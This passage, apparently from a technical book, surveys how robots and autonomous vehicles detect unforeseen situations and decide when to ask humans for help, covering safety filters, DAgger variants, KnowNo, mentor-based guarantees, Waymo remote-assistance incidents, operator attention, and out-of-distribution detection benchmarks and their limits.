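In their experiment, a planner pushed a ball through a small maze in which a block could appear anywhere. Sensors measured the ball's position and speed, but only the camera showed the block. The researchers compared three encoders and calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazards.

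| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's encoder had learned to predict its own next latent state, and that state left out the block, although the block was clearly visible in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter on this encoder never both accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one. The filter on the separate encoder did both in 86% of pairs. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%. Runs with the other two filters had even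 fewer wall contacts, but mainly because those filters stopped the planner in most runs.

All three filters met the 2% target on average, to within sampling error. But the first two had a much higher miss rate for the one hazard that their encoders represented badly, which an engineer who checked only the overall rate would not have noticed.

The guarantee also depends on the backup. The researchers tested braking in 2,500 simulated trials, and the ball always came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. Few real robots have such a dependable fallback. The study covers one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions, which may be distributed differently from a planner's. The separate encoder succeeded because its labels included collisions with the block. If no labelled recording had contained a block, its training would have favoured representing one no more than the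 training of the world model's encoder did.

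## Handing control to a human

The automatic fallbacks above can use only what engineers prepared in advance, while a person can add knowledge that the simulator left out. Although the walking robot has no sensor for rot, an operator looking through its camera might notice that one plank of the boardwalk is dark and sagging, and send the robot another way. But people are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask them.

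### When a request is worth its cost

Suppose an agent that acts alone fails with probability p, and a failure costs L. A request costs c, which includes the person's time and the delay, and the agent still fails with probability q after getting an answer. Asking is the better choice when

p · L > c + q · L, or equivalently p > q + c / L.

Suppose a fall costs the robot's owner $5,000, a request for advice costs $5, and the robot still falls in 1% of cases with advice (q = 1%). The robot should then ask whenever p, its probability of falling without advice, is above 1.1%. If all the operators are busy and the wait raises the cost of a request to $250, the threshold rises to 6%. If the robot may slide while it waits, q rises too, because the advice can come too late. A detector score that justifies a request when an operator is free may therefore not justify one when all of them are busy.

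Engineers can estimate L, c and q from records, but p is harder to estimate. A detector's score at best ranks situations by risk, and engineers need recorded failures of the same kind to convert it into a probability. Under this rule, the robot on the rotten boardwalk keeps walking because its estimate of p stays near zero until the plank breaks.

The loss also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, designed an agent that learns to recognise irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agent tries to avoid these states and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it made better use of human interventions than existing methods. A supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch the whole training run, but the agent asks for help only after the mistake, which is more acceptable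 when a robot drops an object than when it falls.

### Triggers for a request

Much of the work on requests for human control grew out of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. A robot that learns from demonstrations makes small errors and drifts into situations the demonstrator never encountered. In DAgger, the robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the robot retrains on the enlarged data set. This takes a lot of the expert's time and can put an unskilled robot in control, so later versions regulate when the robot acts and when the expert does.

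EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) trains an ensemble of policies and lets the robot act only if its action is close to the expert's and the variance among the ensemble's proposed actions is below a threshold. The first condition requires an expert to propose an action at every step, which is possible in training but after deployment would defeat the purpose of asking a human for help only when needed. That leaves the variance test, which misses a wrong action if the policies agree on it, as they did in Ahmed and Begum's sweet-picking task.

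ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a measure of risk and a budget. The robot asks for help if the disagreement among its policies is high or if the risk is high, where

risk = 1 − Q,

and Q is a learned estimate of the probability of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The user chooses the share of steps on which the robot may ask. With a budget of 1%, each threshold sits at the 99th percentile of the values recorded so far, so the two tests together may trigger on up to 2% of steps. The human then keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

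Ten people tested ThriftyDAgger by each supervising three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, it improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%. But requests for help stay within the budget only while new states resemble the recorded ones. In an unfamiliar building, every step might exceed the threshold, and the robot would use up a day's requests in minutes.

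KnowNo (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) is designed for robots that use a language model to plan. It works in these steps:

1. Collect calibration scenarios in which a person has marked the correct next action among several candidates. Record the probability that the language model gives to the correct one.
2. Use split conformal prediction to turn these probabilities into a cut-off.
3. In a new scenario, have the model propose candidates and give each a probability, then discard those below the cut-off.
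4. If one candidate remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person tells a robot running KnowNo to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl and 0.12 to everything else combined. Both bowls are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use. If the cut-off is calibrated for a target of 85%, the options above it include the correct action in at least 85% of new scenarios on average, provided those scenarios resemble the ones used for calibration. When the robot asks, it succeeds only if the person chooses correctly. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

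The method detects ambiguity only when the language model spreads its probability across several options. If the model assigned a probability of 0.95 to the metal bowl, it would be the only remaining candidate, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

### A benchmark with new tasks and a new helper

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested whether rules for handing over control work when both the task and the helper are unfamiliar. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for Yield and Request Control), an agent called the novice has mastered a set of training tasks. It then faces altered tasks, such as larger mazes, harder game levels or blocks in different colours, alongside an expert trained or programmed to do them. At every step, a coordination rule determines which of the two acts. The researchers must choose this rule without access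 to the expert or the new tasks.

When the expert acts, the step earns

R − α · R̄,

where R is the task's reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is the price of help, between 0 and 1. If the expert averages 0.5 per step and α = 0.4, each step of help costs 0.2. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each rule over a range of prices.

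The researchers set the thresholds on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained copy of the novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. This works if the weak copy does about as badly on the training tasks as the novice will on the new ones, and they left out environments where they couldn't get the two to match. The method therefore requires some knowledge of how badly the novice will do, which nobody would have for a genuinely novel situation.

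They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, comprising grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. One of the stronger methods asked for help at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. Scores based on the novice's confidence in its own action beat a novelty detector called Deep SVDD by a significant margin in ten environments. In ten of the 19, all practical methods fell well short of a coordination rule trained with access to the expert and the new tasks, so better timing of requests was possible.

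First-place counts do not show how large the differences were, and simulated experts never get tired or distracted. Still, random requests did well, which suggests that the scores often carried little information about when help would be useful. Danesh and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained coordination rules on the new tasks. In 15 environments, rules given the raw observations did better than rules given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. A network trained only to act may not clearly represent when it needs help.

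### Guarantees that depend on a mentor

Theorists have asked what an agent could achieve with an ideal helper. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework, named after the title's initials. For each input, a KWIK learner must either make a prediction or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then sees the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit. The known states of E3 and R-max work similarly.

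A simple KWIK learner keeps a list of possible rules and predicts only when all of them agree. Suppose the walking robot has 1,000 candidate rules for which planks will hold, one of which is right, and its observations are noise-free. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one wrong rule, so there can be at most 999. A learner that is allowed mistakes can follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine. Avoiding all mistakes can therefore require far more questions than the mistakes it prevents. The guarantee of no mistakes holds only if the true rule is on the list. If a plank's strength depends on rot and no candidate rule accounts for it, all the remaining rules may agree on a plank that breaks.

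*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses dangers that the designers can't specify. The agent has a very large set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a level β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among them. For example, if β = 0.95 and the most probable models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08, the agent considers all three, because the first two total only 0.90. It prefers a policy with returns of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in these models to one with returns of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, because the worst case is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

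The agent may also defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. It defers if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

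Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise it. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model and c is how probable a particular rival model is compared with it. The rival matches the true model until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can count against the rival before E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set and expects nothing from any plan that causes E. The designers don't need to have thought of E.

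Of these results, this one comes closest to a guarantee about genuine novelty, but it has drawbacks. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a bound of 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so the agent has as much reason to avoid its first wooden bridge as its first rotten one. It also requires the true world to be among the models, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

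*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) limits the number of requests instead. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar inputs, so that using the mentor's action for input x′ when the input is x lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most K · ‖x − x′‖, for some constant K.

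Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, in 10,000 equal sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the others. With K = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million steps with 1,000 requests, at least 90% of the sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong there half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

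The problem becomes easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm then follows the policies that have agreed best with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random now and then, and always when the current input is far from every earlier input where a request led to the same action. Its regret and rate of requests both go to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents whose actions have lasting effects and that must also collect reward without resets.

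The number of requests in the follow-up grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

for T steps and n input variables. For a robot with twelve joint angles as its input, this gives about 590,000 requests in the first million steps, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. At fifty steps a second, a million steps take five and a half hours, and the operator would have to answer 29 questions a second. Plaut and colleagues concede that the growth is barely slower than T when n is large, and suggest that starting from recorded data could help. They also compare the algorithm's need for exact distances between states to requiring a perfect OOD detector.

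In both models with a mentor, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, no matter how many requests the agent has already made. The performance guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so an agent can satisfy them and still fail about as often as a bad mentor would. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy the agent unless some mentor is almost always safe.

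### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote staff. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the staff give the cars guidance and do not drive them.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests spiked and backed up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to pull over. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have made it harder for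 some cars to reach anyone.

The capacity of a remote team depends on its load,

load = request rate × handling time / number of operators.

Waymo's account does not give these figures, so the ones here are illustrative, except for Axios' estimate of about 1,000 Waymo cars in the city. Suppose each car normally sends one request every two hours, each request takes one minute to answer, and 12 operators are on duty. The cars then send 500 requests an hour, which create 8.3 hours of work for the 12 operators, a load of 0.69. If dark traffic signals make each moving car send two requests an hour, the total rises to 2,000 an hour and the load to 2.8.

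The operators can answer only 720 requests an hour, so cars start to pile up. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when only 360 cars are still moving, which together generate 720 requests an hour. The other 640 are stopped, each for an average of 53 minutes per request. About half that many would be stopped within 21 minutes of the power failure.

Delays can become serious before the load reaches 1. For a single operator with randomly timed requests and variable handling times, a standard formula gives an average wait of

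handling time × load / (1 − load).

With a handling time of one minute, the wait is one minute at a load of 0.5, nine minutes at 0.9 and 19 minutes at 0.95. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but no team can keep up for long with a load above 1.

A company that staffs remote assistance for ordinary days assumes that its cars will need help at different times, but a blackout affects hundreds of them at once. Each request may have been justified by that car's own uncertainty, but together the requests put far more load on the operators. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent.

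One answer could also have served many cars, because their requests all concerned the same power failure. Waymo's remedy partly achieves this. The company said it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but they also remove a check where a car misjudges an intersection. The remedy is specific to power failures, so another city-wide surprise could still produce a spike in requests.

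### Wrong answers and missing questions

In other incidents, more operators might not have helped. In January 2026, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The failure was the assistant's, since the car had detected that it needed help and received an answer in time.

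If a fleet's human assistants answer 500 questions an hour and are right 99.9% of the time, they still give a wrong answer every two hours on average. Cohen and Hutter also note that a mentor who can be trusted to act safely may not recognise danger in what someone else is about to do. Assistants face this harder task when they check a car's interpretation of a camera image.

Most of the reports about school buses do not mention a remote assistant. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, at least five of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, and in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls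 self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble on freeways. The company paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

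On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

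The DMV's public statements leave it unclear whether the cars had asked for help. If they hadn't, they had treated a closed lane as ordinary road, and more operators would not have helped. If they had, the guidance was wrong or came too late. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall because its cars may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. That description seems to fit cars that didn't ask for help better than cars that received wrong or late guidance, but it isn't conclusive.

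A second recall filed the same day concerned intersections where people direct traffic. According to The Straits Times, it followed a collision in which a car had acted on an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. A car in that position may detect nothing unusual, because an intersection with no visible officer looks ordinary. It needs a record that someone was directing traffic a moment earlier to determine that it should wait or request human help.

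These situations were foreseeable. By the time Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, had pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo also trains its software in simulation, where it says the software drives billions of miles. In February 2026, it introduced a world model to generate situations too rare to record in quantity, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. Closed lanes are far more common than these events, but the amount and variety of simulated driving evidently did not ensure that the cars handled closed lanes correctly or recognised when they couldn't.

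### How quickly a person can take over

A person who takes over also needs time to understand the situation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without any urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 m in 2.7 seconds and 714 m in 25.7 seconds.

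A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds may be steering before fully understanding the surrounding traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. Their accuracy about the number and positions of cars improved with scene length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

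A remote operator has a limited view and a network delay. Human help is therefore most useful when the agent can first reach a state where waiting is safe. The Cruise taxi in the 2023 crash had reached such a state before it moved again. On a freeway, stopping in a lane is itself dangerous, so a car needs to recognise a road closure early enough to slow down or leave the freeway while it waits for the operator to respond.

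### Attention after false alarms

People also respond less to alarms that are usually false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

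In the earlier example of a detector that catches 95% of failures, only 9% of its alarms were correct. An operator who followed the students' pattern would respond to about 9% of the alarms. Since the operator can't tell which alarms are genuine, only about 8 of every 100 failures would get a response. This estimate extrapolates below the range of alarm accuracy that Bliss and colleagues tested, and an operator with more information about each alarm could do better.

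Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies of people working with imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. This measure of reliability counts correct silences as well as correct alarms, so a detector for rare failures can easily exceed 70% while almost all its alarms are false. Reliability is therefore a poor target for a robot's system for requesting help, and engineers would learn more from the share of requests in which the operator's answer changed what the robot did.

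Remote assistants can't ignore requests as the students could, because the car waits for an answer. An inattentive assistant would more likely reply quickly out of habit. If 99 of 100 confirmation requests should be answered yes, an assistant who always says yes is right 99% of the time but catches none of the car's mistakes. An employer could detect this by occasionally inserting test questions with known answers, though this would add to the assistants' workload.

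## How the signals perform when the novelty was not foreseen

A test set cannot contain truly unforeseen changes, because someone has to think of a change before a test can include it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) concede in *Can you trust your Agent?* that the five changes in their experiment stopped being unknown once they had defined them. They use these changes as stand-ins for true unknowns.

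A stand-in for unforeseen novelty is less convincing when the people who chose it also built the detector. An engineer who works on prediction error will readily think of altered dynamics, and one who works on novelty scores will think of altered images. Either engineer can also keep adjusting the detector until it finds the changes in the test. The test score may then overstate how well the detector would find other changes.

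### Tests that the designers could not see

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) separated the two roles in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA's summary, *SAIL-ON*, lists an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as examples of conditions that troops face and AI systems handle badly.

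*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams in the programme built agents, while six other teams built the tests and kept the novelties secret from the agent builders. The tests included Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly and CartPole, along with image and activity recognition. The programme sorted novelties into eight types. The paper's chess examples of these include extra columns on the board, an opponent who takes longer over each move, and captured pieces that return after a delay. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one.

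A trial was a series of games. The first games were normal, and at some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling the agent. Three measures described detection:

- **Correctly detected trials:** the share of trials in which the agent reported novelty after it had arrived and not before.
- **False positives:** the share of trials in which the agent reported novelty too early at least once.
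- **Delay:** the number of games between the arrival of the novelty and the report, counting correctly detected trials only.

Other measures described how well the agent coped, in comparison with a strong baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty. With A for the agent's performance and B for the baseline's, the main two were

reaction = A_after / B_before and improvement = A_after / (A_after + B_after).

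If the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 15% afterwards, and the agent wins 60% afterwards, its reaction score is 0.75 and its improvement score is 0.8. An improvement score of 0.5 means that the agent did no better than the baseline.

The share of correctly detected trials can be high for an agent that detects nothing. Suppose an agent ignores the game and reports novelty at random, with a probability of 2% after each game, and the novelty arrives after 20 games of a 100-game trial. The chance that it says nothing for 20 games and then makes a report during the other 80 is

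0.98²⁰ × (1 − 0.98⁸⁰) = 0.53.

The agent gets credit for 53% of the trials, and only its false-positive rate of 33% shows that the credit is undeserved. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report a similar effect in *OpenMIND* with a planning agent they entered in the programme. The evaluation contained so much novelty that false positives helped the agent's detection score. When they removed a partly random detector from the version that played a clone of Angry Birds, the share of correctly detected trials fell along with the false positives.

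Holder and colleagues summarise the evaluations as lessons instead of scores. One lesson was that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents that could not adapt still coped, because their method didn't rely on the detail that had changed. Identifying the type of novelty also did not significantly help agents adapt.

OpenMIND shows how an agent can cope without understanding what has changed. When something blocked its plan, it could try removing the unfamiliar object, and when it saw nothing new but the game had not ended, it could shoot at anything in sight. Musliner and colleagues also concluded that some random variation in behaviour would have got the agent past certain obstacles without detecting the novelty. These tactics suit a game the agent can replay after losing. The walking robot from the earlier sections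 needs a warning more, because it may get only one attempt at a rotten boardwalk.

SAIL-ON's secrecy was also incomplete. According to Musliner and colleagues, the test builders gave the agent teams a few example novelties of different types, and every team knew that some novelty was coming. Holder and colleagues add that hiding the novelties makes it hard for reviewers to verify results, and that nobody has a clear way to measure in advance how hard a novelty will be. A good score could therefore mean that the hidden changes were easy.

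### Nine anomalies in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, instead makes its anomalies public, so anyone can rerun the comparison or tune a detector to them. They trained each of eight detectors on 30 normal runs of the lunar lander, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine anomalies. Each test run lasted up to 500 steps, with the anomaly starting at step 166.

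The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The last column shows the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Mean delay (steps) | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
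| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Abrupt regime switch | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 | 1% |
| Engine command stuck | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
| Scaled dynamics | Smallest sampled error | 0.927 | 297 | 17% |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | Smallest sampled error | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |
| Delayed observations | Smallest sampled error | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |
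| Dynamics altered for one action | Smallest sampled error | 0.636 | 334 | 88% |

The first four anomalies change the readings themselves. A delayed observation is harder to spot because it is a real reading from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal on its own. In the last row, the altered dynamics applied only when the lander fired its main engine. The best-ranking detector had the maximum delay of 334 steps, so it never raised a useful alarm. The cumulative-sum test was the fastest detector for this anomaly, raising an alarm after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its alarms carried no information about the change.

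An engineer preparing for unforeseen changes has to choose a detector before knowing which row of the table applies. For ranking, using the smallest-sampled-error detector throughout was nearly as good as picking the best detector for each anomaly in hindsight, with a mean AUROC of 0.874 against 0.893. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720, the Mahalanobis distance 0.649 and the cumulative-sum test 0.495.

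How soon a detector raised the alarm depended more on its threshold than on its AUROC. The smallest-sampled-error detector had the best mean AUROC, but its threshold was the largest error in held-out normal data, and it took 272 steps on average to raise the alarm. The time-series detector, with a mean AUROC of 0.839, took only 49. With scaled dynamics, the time-series detector ranked the steps nearly as well as the smallest-sampled-error detector and raised the alarm after 27 steps rather than 297.

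Mild changes were harder to detect than severe ones. The smallest-sampled-error detector had an AUROC of 0.608 when the lander's state changed 15% more per step than it should, and 0.927 when it changed 120% more. The benchmark counts every step after an anomaly starts as abnormal, so these figures don't show whether the missed changes were dangerous.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the ranking of detectors can depend on the task. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro altered the physics of two balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images of the video game Pong, keeping only the altered versions in which the trained policy failed. They compared an ensemble with two methods that need less compute, MC Dropout and MC DropConnect. Both randomly switch off parts of a single network, run it several times and measure the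 spread of its outputs.

| Task | Ensemble | MC Dropout | MC DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.993 | 0.780 | 0.992 |
| Pendulum | 0.619 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| Pong | 0.910 | not tested | 0.828 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles did best overall, partly because their results varied least between trials. But the paper's figures are the best AUROC over several altered versions and repeated trials. When CartPole's pole was four times its normal length, the ensemble averaged 0.883 over five trials and MC DropConnect 0.880, nearly a tie. On Pendulum, the ensemble was the worst of the three methods. Many of the changes were extreme, such as ten times normal gravity, and a simpler check would probably have detected them.

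### Whether an alarm predicts a failure

A detector can recognise every change in a benchmark and still be a poor guide to when the agent needs to stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. Under this definition, rejecting an unfamiliar image that the model classifies correctly is a mistake, and so is accepting a familiar image that it gets wrong. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, very good out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores could make a system seem safer than it was, and the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors.

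Haider and colleagues tested the same distinction on an agent that acts. Their policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and carry it to a target, and succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then made the box twice as large in each dimension, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it slide sideways at a constant speed. They ran 100 episodes with each change and recorded an accident whenever the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

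Each episode that ended in an accident was replayed to find the latest moment at which a warning would have been early enough. Each replay froze the arm one step earlier than the last, until freezing it prevented the accident. A warning counted only if it came by that moment. The thresholds were set so that 99% of normal steps stayed below them, using normal data alone because nobody would have data on an unforeseen change.

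The table shows results for the smallest-sampled-error detector, which did best of the three tested. The numbers of timely warnings are calculated from the published rates.

| Change | Task failures | Accidents | Preventable accidents | AUROC | Timely warnings | Accident-free episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 86 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 51 | 98% |
| Heavier box | 18 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 13 | 56% |
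| Sphere | 44 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 11 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 9 | 52% |
| Moving box | 56 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 20 | 100% |

In total, the detector warned in time of 122 of the 151 preventable accidents. It also flagged about three quarters of the disturbed episodes without an accident. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, because the policy often failed at the task without dropping anything. With the larger box, it failed in at least 34 of the 48 accident-free episodes. But an alarm that sounds in every episode with a moving box can't help an operator decide which ones to interrupt.

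The heavier box is the closest of the five to the rotten plank. Its position and shape were normal, and its weight mattered only when the arm began to lift it. All 30 accidents were preventable, but the smallest-sampled-error detector warned in time of only 13. The nearest-neighbour score warned in time of three and the recurrent forecasting network of four, although all three detectors had almost the same AUROC. For the moving box, the main problem was the fallback. Freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, so even a perfect detector would have left 41.

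In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered only the camera images given to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy. The simulated objects, physics and instructions stayed the same, and each altered run began from the same simulated state as an unaltered one. OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

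Mahato and Ren then looked for signs of approaching failure. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. The rectangle was present throughout, so the probe can't have relied on it alone. A disagreement score, which measured how much the proposed actions varied when the image shifted slightly, did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.496.

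The AUROC overstates the result. The researchers fitted and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so it could have learned to recognise particular moments in familiar episodes. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images, the best probe raised 3.3 separate warnings per normal episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of the 100 normal episodes. The researchers also changed the colours but recorded no failures, so that condition provides no evidence about detection. The lack of failures is odd, given how often the policy failed on unaltered images.

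### Situations that look the same

Some limits hold for any detector, regardless of its design or training data. Suppose a sound plank and a rotten one give the robot exactly the same readings until it puts its weight down. A detector computes its alarm from those readings, so

P(alarm | rotten) = P(alarm | sound).

If the detector flags 1% of sound planks, it also flags 1% of rotten ones. Adding random numbers, using a larger network or collecting more recordings from the same sensors would not change this.

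Often the readings differ a little. Let d be the total variation distance between the readings from safe and unsafe situations. The probability of an alarm can differ between the two by at most d, so

share of unsafe situations caught ≤ false-alarm rate + d.

Suppose 30% of rotten planks sag visibly, no sound plank does, and the planks look alike in every other way. Then d = 0.3, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of the rotten planks. To catch more, the robot needs a new sensor or must press on the plank first.

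Even if familiar and novel inputs look different, the detector faces a separate difficulty because it learns only from familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that if the novelty may follow any distribution, such training can't in general guarantee that a detector approaches the best possible performance as its training data grow. They also find restricted settings in which learning is possible, for instance when familiar and novel inputs never overlap and the inputs and the learner meet further conditions.

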